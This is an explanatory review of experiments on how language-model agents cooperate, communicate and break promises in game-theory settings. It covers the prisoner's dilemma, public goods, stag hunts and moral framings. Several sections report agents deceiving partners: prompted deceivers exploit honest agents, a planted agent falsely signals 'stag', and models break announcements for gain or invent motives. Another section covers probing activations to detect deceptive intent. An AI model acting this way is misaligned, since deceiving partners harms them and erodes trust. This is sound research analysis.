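In the ten-round games, Affonso distinguishes models that cooperate throughout, models that defect only in the last round, and models that defect from the start.

| Cooperation (percent) | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
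| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Against tit for tat, Gemini 3 Pro's pattern of cooperating and then defecting at the end earns 32, the highest possible total. GPT-5 Nano's near-constant defection would earn about 14, so better calculation doesn't explain it, at least against opponents who reciprocate. People usually cooperate in 10 to 20 percent of last rounds, and most of these models cooperate either more or less often than that.

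Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10, the last round. Affonso suggests that it values cooperation for its own sake, but a simpler explanation fits the numbers equally well: Opus may just have kept reciprocating without treating the last round as special. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after a defection. At those rates, it would have cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10 if about 59 percent of its opponents had cooperated in round 9. Affonso acknowledges that the design cannot rule out that Opus was simply not inclined to apply backward induction.

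A second experiment found similar differences between models. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, always rewarding cooperation and often overlooking defection. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating while taking the larger share. The models also learned whether their partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation, and saw a picture of its facial expression after each round.

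With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10, so whether it defects at the end seems to depend on the setting. Someone who knew which model an agent ran on could still exploit these tendencies, for instance by defecting first against a model that would otherwise cooperate to the end.

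### How much the provider explains

Affonso concludes that the provider, and by implication its training, is the main predictor of a model's cooperation. The best evidence is the four Claude models that cooperated at least 69 percent of the time, but all four played only scripted opponents. Several of those scripts reward cooperation, and one never defects. Anthropic's two cheaper Haiku models, which also played other language models, cooperated about 40 percent of the time, less than Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o Mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash did under the same design.

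Different opponents probably explain much of the gap in cooperation between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In rounds after the first, Opus's opponent had cooperated on the previous move 72 percent of the time, and Haiku's only 50 percent. If Opus had faced the same mix of moves as Haiku and responded at its usual rates, it would have cooperated in about 49 percent of these rounds instead of 68. Haiku cooperated in 37 percent, so the gap shrinks from 31 points to 12. This adjustment is rough because opponents such as tit for tat respond to the model's own moves, so a more cooperative model receives more cooperation.

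In the published cooperation rates for the 20 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the provider accounts for about 36 percent of the variance, and the choice between the two experimental designs accounts for about 38 percent. The design is tied to a model's size and price, so neither figure isolates a cause, but they don't support naming the provider as the dominant factor.

Some difference between providers remains. Within the group that faced only scripts, all four Claude models cooperated more than every OpenAI and Google model, and the closest, Gemini 3 Pro, was 13 points behind. Anthropic's models also resembled one another in the wording of their reasoning traces, while OpenAI's tended to resemble other companies' models more than one another. The difference between providers could come from training, as Affonso proposes, but their models also differ in data, size and release date.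 The swings in cooperation within OpenAI and Google suggest that the model version matters at least as much as the company.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Some researchers have blamed low cooperation on training models to reason at length before answering. The most cited evidence is a public goods game in which players could not talk. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each of seven agents 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Each agent chose how many tokens, *c*, to put into a shared project. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the *n* members of the group, so that an agent received

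(20 − *c*) + 1.6 × (total contributions)/*n*

In a group of seven, each token an agent contributes returns only about 0.23 tokens to that agent, so the agent ends up with more by keeping it. But if all seven contribute their full 20 tokens, each receives 32. In each round, the agents also chose between a group without sanctions and one in which members could spend a token to give another member one token or take away three. The prompts did not include a goal for the agents.

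Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in the original experiment, and GPT-4o contributed 13.7. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69 percent of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. In one explanation, it called free-riding the best way to maximize its personal gain. About half the time, o1-preview also gave little, though Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run with it.

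The third reasoning model, o3-mini, doesn't fit the paper's title. At medium effort it almost always contributed around 10 tokens and never counted as a free-rider. Its average contribution rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the last figure again comes from a single run. The models also chose different groups to play in. GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions 98 percent of the time and o1-mini only 28 percent, so o1-mini usually played where nobody could reward it for contributing.

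Three studies show how much the results depend on which models researchers compare. The figures are the percentage of moves that were cooperative or, for the public goods game, the percentage of tokens contributed.

| Study | With extended reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Affonso | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking on: 39.3 | Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking off: 39.8 |
| Affonso | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on: 26.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off: 28.5 |
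| Affonso | DeepSeek R1: 36.6 | DeepSeek V3: 31.0 |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | o1-mini: 27 | GPT-4o: 69 |
| de Melo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 56.7 | Claude 3.5: 56.8 |
| de Melo and colleagues | GPT-5.2: 54.4 | GPT-4o: 42.9 |

Cooperation barely changes when only reasoning is varied. The large differences are between models that also differ in training and age, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge of their own comparison of older and newer models. They also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but left explanations out of the main runs with the older ones.

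The newer models discriminated better between partners, cooperating 91 percent of the time with generous ones and 18 percent with extortionate ones. In a harmony game, where cooperation is the dominant strategy, they cooperated every time. The older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, often because they matched a partner's defection at their own expense. Their low cooperation in this game was plainly a failure of ability. Better reasoning plausibly makes a model more consistent in pursuing whatever aim it has, which would reduce cooperation in a one-shot dilemma and increase it where cooperating gives the higher payoff.

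### Payoffs against morals

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) kept the incentives of a dilemma and gave the moves a moral meaning. It tested nine models in MoralSim, a simulation made up of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In one story, the agent runs an AI company and must decide each month whether to train its model on data that violates users' privacy. If 100 users are available, two firms that respect privacy get 50 each. A lone violator gets 75 and its rival 25, and if both violate, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. In the other stories, the agent can misreport earnings to a business partner despite a contract, or sell a cheaper cleaning product that harms the environment.

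Every model cooperated more in these stories than in a neutral version. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20 to 68 percent and o3-mini's from 20 to 47, but DeepSeek R1's rose only from 1 to 15 and Qwen3-235B's from 0 to 8. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 76 percent, so no model consistently chose the moral action. Because the incentives still favored defection, the increase is good evidence about the models' dispositions. Paraphrasing the prompt changed the moral score by only 1.8 points on average in a test of two of the models.

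All nine models cooperated less when a low payoff could end the game early. Most had their highest cooperation rates in the contract story, where defection harms a partner, and their lowest in the privacy story, where it harms outsiders. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat partners better than competitors. If so, their cooperation depends more on the relationship between the two players than on who is harmed.

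The main experiments used opponents that always cooperated or always defected, whatever the agent did. Defection was the most profitable move in every round, so a high moral score meant a low payoff. With opponents that reciprocated, the moral choice might also have been the profitable one.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde and colleagues kept the instruction to maximize points and changed the rules around the game. They tried repeated play with the same partner; reputation, in which agents meet new partners each round and see those partners' past moves; mediators; and contracts.

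A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, it could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself, and both players get 2 if both delegate. A contract changes the payoffs. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 1.5, each gets 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator then earns less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and cooperating against a defector earns more than the 1 from mutual defection, so cooperation becomes dominant.

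The researchers proved that each of these rules can support full cooperation among selfish players, although the rules that rely on repeated play also need a high enough chance of further rounds. In practice, some rules worked much better than others. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first when all six were equally common and then after a simulation in which higher-earning models became more common.

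| Rule | Equal mixture | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Models that defected in the one-shot game thus cooperated under the same selfish instruction once cooperating benefited them. When the game was repeated, Gemini 3 Flash achieved 63 percent of the possible gain with reasoning and 65 percent without it. The selection results are encouraging but narrow. They show which of six existing models would do well against one another, but do not cover models trained to exploit the rules.

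Reputation worked worst, and more information about a partner's past made it less effective. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Their reciprocity toward familiar partners evidently didn't extend to strangers with a good history.

Contracts and mediators worked better, but they required the agents to write proposals and vote on them before playing. The winning proposal was enforceable, so the agents didn't have to trust each other's promises.

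## What free, non-binding messages change

Cheap talk, unlike an enforceable contract, can change play only by changing what the listener expects, and a sensible listener will ask why the speaker chose to send the message.

### When a listener has reason to believe

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a speaker who knows something the listener does not. Farrell and Rabin illustrate the model with a job applicant, Sally, who wants an employer to think she is somewhat more capable than she is, but not so capable that she gets a job she can't do.

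Suppose ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and Sally always wants the employer to believe a figure 10 points above the truth. If the employer took exact figures at face value, she would add 10. If the employer then subtracted 10, she would add 20, so exact claims can't be trusted. But suppose the employer treats every claim as meaning either "low" (0 to 30) or "high" (30 to 100), and acts on the average of that range, 15 or 65. If Sally's ability is 25, she wants the employer to believe 35, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so she truthfully says "low". If her ability is 35, she wants the employer to believe 45, so she truthfully says "high". Vague messages work because when Sally's ability is low, she can exaggerate only by saying "high", and that would raise the employer's estimate too far above the one she wants. As the speaker's bias grows, the messages have to become vaguer, and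 in this example they carry no information once the bias reaches 25 points.

Even when messages could be informative, there is always also a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker has no reason to prefer one over another. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that babbling is the only equilibrium when the players' preferences are completely opposed, because any response that helped the listener would hurt the speaker.

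In most of the experiments below, agents send messages about what they plan to do. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it then wants to follow the plan. They call it self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the message "I will cooperate" fails both tests. Row would break the promise even if Column believed it, because defection is still dominant. Row also wants Column to cooperate whatever Row plans to do, since Column's cooperation raises Row's payoff from 0 to 3 if Row cooperates and from 1 to 5 if Row defects. A selfish Row would therefore make the promise either way, so Column learns nothing from it. This argument applies only to selfish players, and Farrell and Rabin note that people often behave as if they would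 rather cooperate when the other player does.

Messages have better prospects in a stag hunt. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs, with Artemis's first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, as is both hunting rabbits. Without talk, a hunter should go for the stag only if the other is at least seven-eighths certain to do the same. Artemis's message "I will hunt stag" is self-committing, because if Calliope believes it and hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits. But it isn't self-signaling. Artemis would say it even if she planned to hunt rabbits, because she would then get 8 instead of 7 if Calliope hunted stag. The economist Robert Aumann concluded that Calliope should ignore the message. Farrell and Rabin take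 this objection seriously but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

Talk could also help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for the same reason as in a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a 70 percent chance of a further round, two GRIM players expected 10 each, and a constant defector expected 7.3 against a GRIM player. The GRIM player would expect 2.3 against the defector, and two constant defectors would expect 3.3 each. These payoffs rank in the same order as in a stag hunt, so a promise that would be worthless in a single round can be self-committing when the game is likely to continue.

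### One word in a stag hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* tests communication in a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10. Otherwise, the stag hunters get 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 3. In groups of four different models, agents never hunted stag when they could not communicate. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, they hunted stag 96.7 percent of the time. In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the rate rose from 52.2 to 100 percent. The most common word in cooperative rounds was "stag".

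This game is especially favorable to cheap talk because hunting hare yields 3 whatever the others do. An agent that plans to hunt hare therefore gains nothing by saying "stag", so Aumann's objection doesn't apply. Agents that could send messages were also instructed to find a word that would help them coordinate, while those that couldn't were instructed to consider the risk of coordination failure. Some of the increase may therefore come from the instructions.

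A follow-up, *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), planted an agent that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted hare. Without it, all four agents hunted stag in 77 percent of rounds. With it, they never could, since the planted agent always hunted hare. Among the other agents, 98 percent hunted stag in the first round, 43 percent in the second and still 38 percent in the fifth, although hunting stag had earned them nothing, because one hare hunter is enough to lose the stag.

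Mixtral and DeepSeek models usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama models usually kept trying. The models that switched averaged 2.42 points a round and the others 0.45. GPT-4o doesn't fit El Mir and colleagues' description of these as two stable types, because it switched for good in all 27 of its games in groups of four but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five or six.

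The planted agent earned 3 a round, the same as it would have earned by honestly announcing "hare", so it gained nothing by lying. The experiment therefore measures how other agents respond to false signals, but gives no evidence that a model would choose to send them.

El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages each agent could see. When agents knew that they could see only their two neighbors' messages, all four hunted stag in 5 percent of rounds. When the experimenters imposed the same limit without telling them, all four hunted stag in every round. The agents seem to have reacted to knowing about the limit rather than to the missing information. The wording probably contributed too, since the second version also left out the number of players, and the two sets of prompts produced different rates, 70 and 100 percent, even when every agent could see every message.

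### Steadier play in small models

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, compared play with and without messages in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, harmony and snowdrift. In snowdrift, a player does best by defecting against a cooperator but would rather cooperate alone than have both defect. Four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters played each game for ten rounds. When messages were allowed, each player sent one sentence before every move. Each game had six framings, such as business or international relations, which made 96 comparisons in total, with 100 pairs of agents in each condition.

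Lorè and colleagues measured how often agents changed their move from one round to the next. On average, messages reduced the rate of switching from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Switching fell significantly in 71 comparisons, did not clearly change in 20, and rose in five.

Much of the average reduction comes from two models that changed their move almost every round when they had no messages. Qwen 2.5 7B switched 94.4 percent of the time and Granite 3.3 8B 91.7 percent, whereas an agent choosing at random with fixed odds would average at most 50 percent. The two models strictly alternated between moves in most of their games, even in the harmony game, where one move is always better.

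The players usually alternated in step with each other, so they weren't taking turns. They weren't playing tit for tat either, since two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move keep repeating it. Lorè and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may tend to avoid repeating their last answer. Messages cut switching by 83.2 points in Qwen and 73.5 in Granite, but by 14.5 in Gemma 2 9B and 8.3 in Falcon 3 7B. Qwen and Granite, the two alternating models, account for about 87 percent of the overall reduction.

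In a further test, the researchers kept the history of a game fixed and replaced only the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated filler text lowered it by 7.4. Presenting the filler as the partner's message raised switching by 8.2 points. For Falcon, filler worked about as well as the real message. Some of the steadying effect therefore seems to come from any extra text in the prompt, although for Qwen the content mattered too.

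All five reversals involved Falcon or Gemma in social or team framings, so a game's framing can evidently reverse the effect of messages. With messages, Falcon switched more in snowdrift and harmony, and Gemma switched more in harmony and two versions of the stag hunt.

The agents mostly settled on mutual cooperation, though steady play can also be uncooperative, and their average payoffs rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points a round. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that switch between cooperating and defecting at the same time each earn 3 points in half their rounds and 1 point in the other half, for an average of 2. If they cooperate every round instead, they each gain one point a round.

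### Repairing cooperation after an accident

In the prisoner's dilemma run by Tirapongprasert and colleagues, agents could send messages, and the program reversed each intended move with a probability of 10 percent, so a defection could be an accident. Every agent ran on Gemma 3 12B. Neutral agents received no special instructions. Benevolent agents were prompted to care as much about the opponent's payoff as their own and to have no wish to deceive. Deceptive agents were prompted to care more about their own payoff and to consider misleading the opponent.

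Across all the games, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection from 9 to 22 percent. In one game without messages, a neutral agent defected in round 6 to test the other neutral agent. Each then responded to the other's last move, so one returned to cooperation while the other retaliated. From about round 20, both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One wrote that it was defecting that round but hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18.

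Neutral agents broke only about 1 percent of their promises to cooperate, so their partners had good reason to believe them. Deceptive agents broke 84 percent and scored lower. They averaged 1.69 points a round against neutral opponents, compared with 2.33 for each agent when two neutral agents played each other. A player who stops trusting a deceptive partner can defect against that partner without harming anyone else.

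### A free-rider the group cannot shut out

Agents gained much more from deception in a game with a shared resource. Four agents each chose to harvest apples or clean up pollution. Harvesters split the apples and cleaners got none, but the crop failed if pollution built up. It took two cleaners a round to keep pollution from rising.

In a group with three benevolent agents, one deceptive agent earned 3.76 apples a round without messages and 7.13 with them. The benevolent agents' earnings fell from 2.14 apples each to 1.38. The group's total rose from 10.18 to 11.27, which was less than the deceptive agent's own gain. The deceptive agent had pledged to clean in 43 percent of the rounds in which it harvested, and the benevolent agents cleaned more often with messages than without them.

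Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute the difference between the games to whether agents can exclude a deceiver. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can refuse to cooperate with a particular partner. In the cleaning game, an agent that stops cleaning to punish the deceiver also damages the crop for itself and its honest partners, and nobody can keep the deceiver away from the apples. This explanation is plausible, but the games also differ in their payoffs, the number of players, and whether messages are private. A better test would keep the shared resource and let the group bar a member from harvesting.

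Punishment can also leave agents worse off. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* includes a ten-round public goods game in which the shared pot was multiplied by 1.6 and each of four agents could spend one token to take three from another. Messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 percent of the agents' tokens but cut the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Agents would have earned 200 each if they had all contributed nothing and punished nobody. At the published contribution rates, punishment must have reduced the average payoff by about 73 tokens without messages and 158 with them.

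With a multiplier of 4, agents who could talk contributed everything. But in a group of four, that multiplier gives an agent back one token for each token it contributes, so the agent loses nothing by contributing and there is no dilemma.

### Looking for the intention inside the model

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether a deceptive agent's intention could be detected in its activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. They used rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent had promised to cooperate but its recorded move was to defect. The agent had chosen to defect in all but 25 of the 1,261 rounds analyzed. In those 25, it had chosen to cooperate and the program had reversed its move.

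A simple classifier trained on the activations separated the two groups perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that saw only the message scored 0.65, and one that used facts from the prompt, such as earlier moves, scored 0.76. A classifier that used the words of the agent's reasoning trace did no better than guessing.

This result is fragile because it is based on only 25 reversals. The researchers tested the classifier on one fifth of the data at a time, so each test set held only about five reversals. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the score was 0.39 instead of the expected 0.5, which gives some idea of how much chance can move the score in a sample this small.

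The perfect score also has a simpler possible explanation. The activations come from the point where the agent states its move, so the classifier may only be detecting whether the agent is about to write "Cooperate" or "Defect". An agent can choose to defect without intending to mislead, so a better test of deceptive intent would compare defections that follow a false promise with defections that the agent announced honestly.

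### Larger models and mixed results

The experiments by Lorè and colleagues and by Tirapongprasert and colleagues used small models, and their deceivers were either programmed to give false signals or prompted to consider deception. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six larger commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Grok 3, without telling any of them to deceive. Groups of five copies of the same model played a 20-round public goods game with instructions to maximize their own earnings.

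Agents contributed something 59 percent of the time without messages and 92 percent of the time when they could send public ones. Grok 3's rate rose from 4.5 to 95 percent. Claude gave 10 of its 20 tokens without messages and all 20 with public messages. Qwen Plus reached only 62 percent even with both public and private messages, and it often gave less than it had announced.

With private messages alone, agents contributed an average of 70 percent of the time. Seyedin and colleagues argue that private messages can be worse than silence, citing Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose contribution rate fell from 55.5 percent in silence to 31.5 percent with private messages. But in another silent run, Gemini contributed 96 percent of the time. The difference between the two silent runs is larger than the supposed effect of private messages, so this finding is weak. The overall gain from public talk is much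 larger and appears in several models.

A free-rider also did less damage in these games. Qwen contributed nothing when it played with copies of itself without messages, but a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent sustained 99.5 percent cooperation when they could exchange messages, even though no agent could punish another. The deceiver's success in the apple game may therefore depend partly on its instructions.

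Other comparisons found smaller or opposite effects. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave agents cooperative or selfish personalities and had them play in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. With messages, Llama 4 Maverick generally cooperated more in English and Arabic but less in Vietnamese.

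In Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o learned to coordinate better without messages than with them. Farrell and Rabin's analysis suggests a possible reason. If both players speak at the same time and each names their own favorite outcome, the messages conflict and don't help them coordinate.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that natural-language messages raised cooperation in stag hunts between a cooperative agent and a selfish one, but had almost no effect in one-shot snowdrift games. A later 2026 paper with the same main title reports that structured messages tended to reduce cooperation when a selfish agent was involved, though the size and direction of the effect depended on the model.

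Talk can also change how people treat a model. In *Playing Against the Machine*, people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2, with an 80 percent chance of another round, above the 35 percent at which mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium given the payoffs. A single chat before the game raised people's cooperation from 49 to 84 percent, and chatting before every round added less than a further one point. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten whether or not it could chat, and it rarely defected first. The chat therefore seems to have worked mainly by reassuring people that GPT-5.2 would cooperate, which it was already likely to do.

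## Broken promises and lies

An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects may have lied, but it may also have misread the rules or changed its plans. Researchers who record only messages and moves often can't tell which.

### Errors, changes of mind, lies and bluffs

A broken announcement is a final action that differs from the action announced for that player. For example, an agent might tell its group that it will put five tokens into a shared pool and then put in none. The term applies whatever the reason for the mismatch.

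An agent may break a promise by mistake. In an example from *From Apology to Action* (2026), Claude called it cooperation when both players chose Option A, although Option A meant defection. An agent that confuses the labels in this way can promise to cooperate and then choose Option A.

An agent may also change its mind. In the volunteer's dilemma, one member of a group has to give up a small gain or everyone suffers a large loss. An agent may sincerely offer to volunteer, then hear two others offer and decide it isn't needed.

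A lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that others will believe it. An agent that says it will give five tokens after deciding to give none has lied, even if it later changes its mind and gives all five. A false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it. In a resource game, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, falsely told their agents that green energy would regenerate the environment. An agent that believed this and repeated it to a neighbor would not be lying.

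A bluff is a move or claim, allowed by the rules, that misrepresents hidden information, such as a large bet on a weak poker hand. In the resource game, agents could declare their next attack. Bhandary and colleagues found that agents made deceptive declarations even without permission to lie. Giving them permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, not direct backstabbing.

Deception, the broadest of these terms, means using words or moves to cause, or try to cause, a false belief in another player for some purpose. A player who cooperates for nine rounds in order to exploit a partner's trust in the tenth deceives that partner without saying anything false.

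The record of a game often fits more than one of these descriptions. In another game from *From Apology to Action*, Claude proposed that both players choose Option B, the cooperative move, and then defected while its opponent cooperated. Claude lied if it had already decided to defect when it made the proposal, but it changed its mind if it decided afterward. To tell the difference, researchers need evidence of what an agent intended before it spoke.

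### What an agent gains by deviating

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied broken announcements in one-shot games. Every player has a public announcement, and then each privately chooses an action. An agent's gain from deviating is

(its best possible payoff if the others act as announced) − (its payoff if everyone acts as announced)

In one of the games, a public goods game, three players hold 5 tokens each. The experimenters multiply whatever the players put into a pool by 1.5 and divide it equally. If all three announce 5 and keep their word, the pool of 15 becomes 22.5 and each player gets 7.5. If one player gives 0 instead, the pool of 10 becomes 15 and each player receives 5. The player who gave 0 also keeps the original 5 tokens and ends up with 10, a gain of 2.5 from breaking the promise. The other two end up with 5 each, and the group's total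 falls from 22.5 to 20.

This calculation assumes that the other players keep their word. If all three deviate, each ends up with 5, which is less than they would have received by being honest.

Shi and colleagues sort deviations by their effect on the agent's own payoff and on the group's welfare, which they measure differently in different games.

| Class | Agent's own payoff | Group's welfare |
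|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Rises | Does not fall |
| Selfish | Rises | Falls |
| Altruistic | Does not rise | Rises |
| Sabotaging | Does not rise | Does not rise |

Giving 0 in the public goods game is selfish, but in a fishing game, breaking an announcement can help everyone. Three players each catch up to 5 fish, and if the total exceeds 9, the lake collapses and they all get nothing. Suppose an agent has announced 2 and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone follows through, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. Catching 1 instead is a win-win deviation because it saves the lake and the agent earns 1. Catching 0 also saves the lake, but it is altruistic because the agent earns nothing.

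Shi and colleagues call every deviation from an announcement a lie, even one that rescues the whole group. In this report, each deviation is a broken announcement, which may or may not be a lie.

### Nine models in six games

The other four games are the volunteer's dilemma, the diner's dilemma, the El Farol bar and the weakest link. In the diner's dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each does better by ordering the expensive dish. The El Farol bar is enjoyable only if fewer than half the players go. In the weakest link, the lowest effort in the group sets everyone's reward, and each player's own effort reduces their payoff.

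Shi and colleagues tested nine models in groups of three, four and five. The prompt told each model to maximize its payout and listed every player's announcement, including its own. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer. On average, the models deviated from their announcements in 56.6 percent of scenarios.

A model that ignored its own announcement would differ from it about 67 percent of the time on average, whatever rule it used to choose its actions. The experimenters gave each model every possible announcement equally often, so such a model would differ from its announcement half the time in the three games with two actions and five times in six in the three games with six actions. The models' actual average is 10 points lower, so the announcements had some influence, but not much.

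| Deviation rate (percent) | All games | Public goods | Volunteer's dilemma | El Farol bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68 | 82 | 50 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 83 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 83 | 37 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59 | 37 | 63 | 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57 | 46 | 53 | 97 |
| Qwen3-235B | 57 | 83 | 7 | 87 |
| GPT-5-nano | 56 | 50 | 24 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54 | 29 | 40 | 66 |
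| Qwen3-30B | 29 | 0 | 13 | 85 |
| *A model ignoring its own announcement* | 67 | 83 | 50 | 50 |

GPT-5-mini matched the baseline in all six games, and its deviations were mostly profitable, so it seems to have chosen the action with the highest payoff regardless of what it had announced. Qwen3-30B kept every announcement in the public goods game. The larger Qwen model kept nearly all of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma, but in the public goods game it broke them whenever it had announced a contribution above zero.

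In the El Farol game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it announced almost every time. If the other players had kept to their announcements, about half of these switches would have raised Claude's payoff and most of the others would have lowered it. But Claude may have predicted that the others would deviate too, in which case some of the deviations that count as sabotaging were reasonable gambles. Shi and colleagues raise this possibility for the volunteer's dilemma.

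Models took win-win deviations 72.9 percent of the time when these were available, compared with 38.4 percent for selfish ones. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are less willing to gain at others' expense, but the weakest-link game lowers the second figure. In that game, a player earns 3 times the group's lowest effort minus 2 times their own. If an agent has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest effort among the others is 2, keeping its word earns −4. Dropping to 2 earns 2 and leaves the others' earnings unchanged, while dropping to 1 earns only 1 and reduces the others' earnings. An agent that drops to 2 is counted as passing up a selfish opportunity, the drop to 1, even though an entirely selfish agent would make the same choice.

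The public goods game and the diner's dilemma are better tests of restraint because every profitable deviation in them harms the group. The published rates imply that models took about 66 percent of their selfish opportunities in the first game and about 76 percent in the second. These figures are close to the win-win rate, so the evidence for restraint is weak.

### What the models' explanations mention

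The models also gave brief reasons for their choices. Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, rate whether the reasons behind 20,428 deviations showed awareness of breaking an announcement. About 50 percent did not mention the announcement, and another 4 percent mentioned it without acknowledging a change. About 30 percent acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Only 16 percent contained words such as "betray" or strategic reasoning about the announcement.

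Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models break promises without verbalized awareness, but this is true of only four of the nine if a neutral acknowledgment counts as awareness. GPT-5-mini's reasoning left out the announcement in 83 percent of its deviations, compared with 19 percent for Qwen3-235B. Because the models were prompted to reason briefly, such an omission is weak evidence that a model had overlooked the announcement.

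Some of the examples are hard to interpret. Qwen3-30B explained that catching more than the 0 fish it had announced would violate its promise and concluded that 0 was best, yet its recorded catch was 5. Either the model made a mistake or its catch was recorded incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also caught 5 after an announcement of 0, and wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". The judge gave this explanation the highest score for strategic awareness, but the experimenters had chosen the announcement, so Claude was inventing a motive for a decision it had not made.

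### Whether an assigned announcement is a promise

This raises an obvious objection to the whole experiment. The models had promised nothing, so there was no promise for them to break.

Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same choices and so that they could separate willingness to deviate from skill in choosing what to announce. They add that models that deviate even from assigned commitments would probably deviate from their own.

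Assigning announcements makes the models easier to compare, but the prediction about self-chosen announcements is less convincing. An agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to keep, while an assigned one may be foolish to keep, such as the announcement of 2 fish, which would have destroyed the lake if kept.

The objection also has limits, because the prompt told each model that it had made the announcement, and the model had no information to the contrary. The results are therefore some evidence of how readily models go against an announcement they take to be their own when instructed to maximize a payout. But they are not evidence of lying, because no model made a statement and the other players existed only as a line in the prompt.

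### Private plans and public announcements

In a follow-up study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), models chose their own announcements. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and what it would say. The agents then made public announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions. After each round, they rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5, and the next planning prompt included those ratings.

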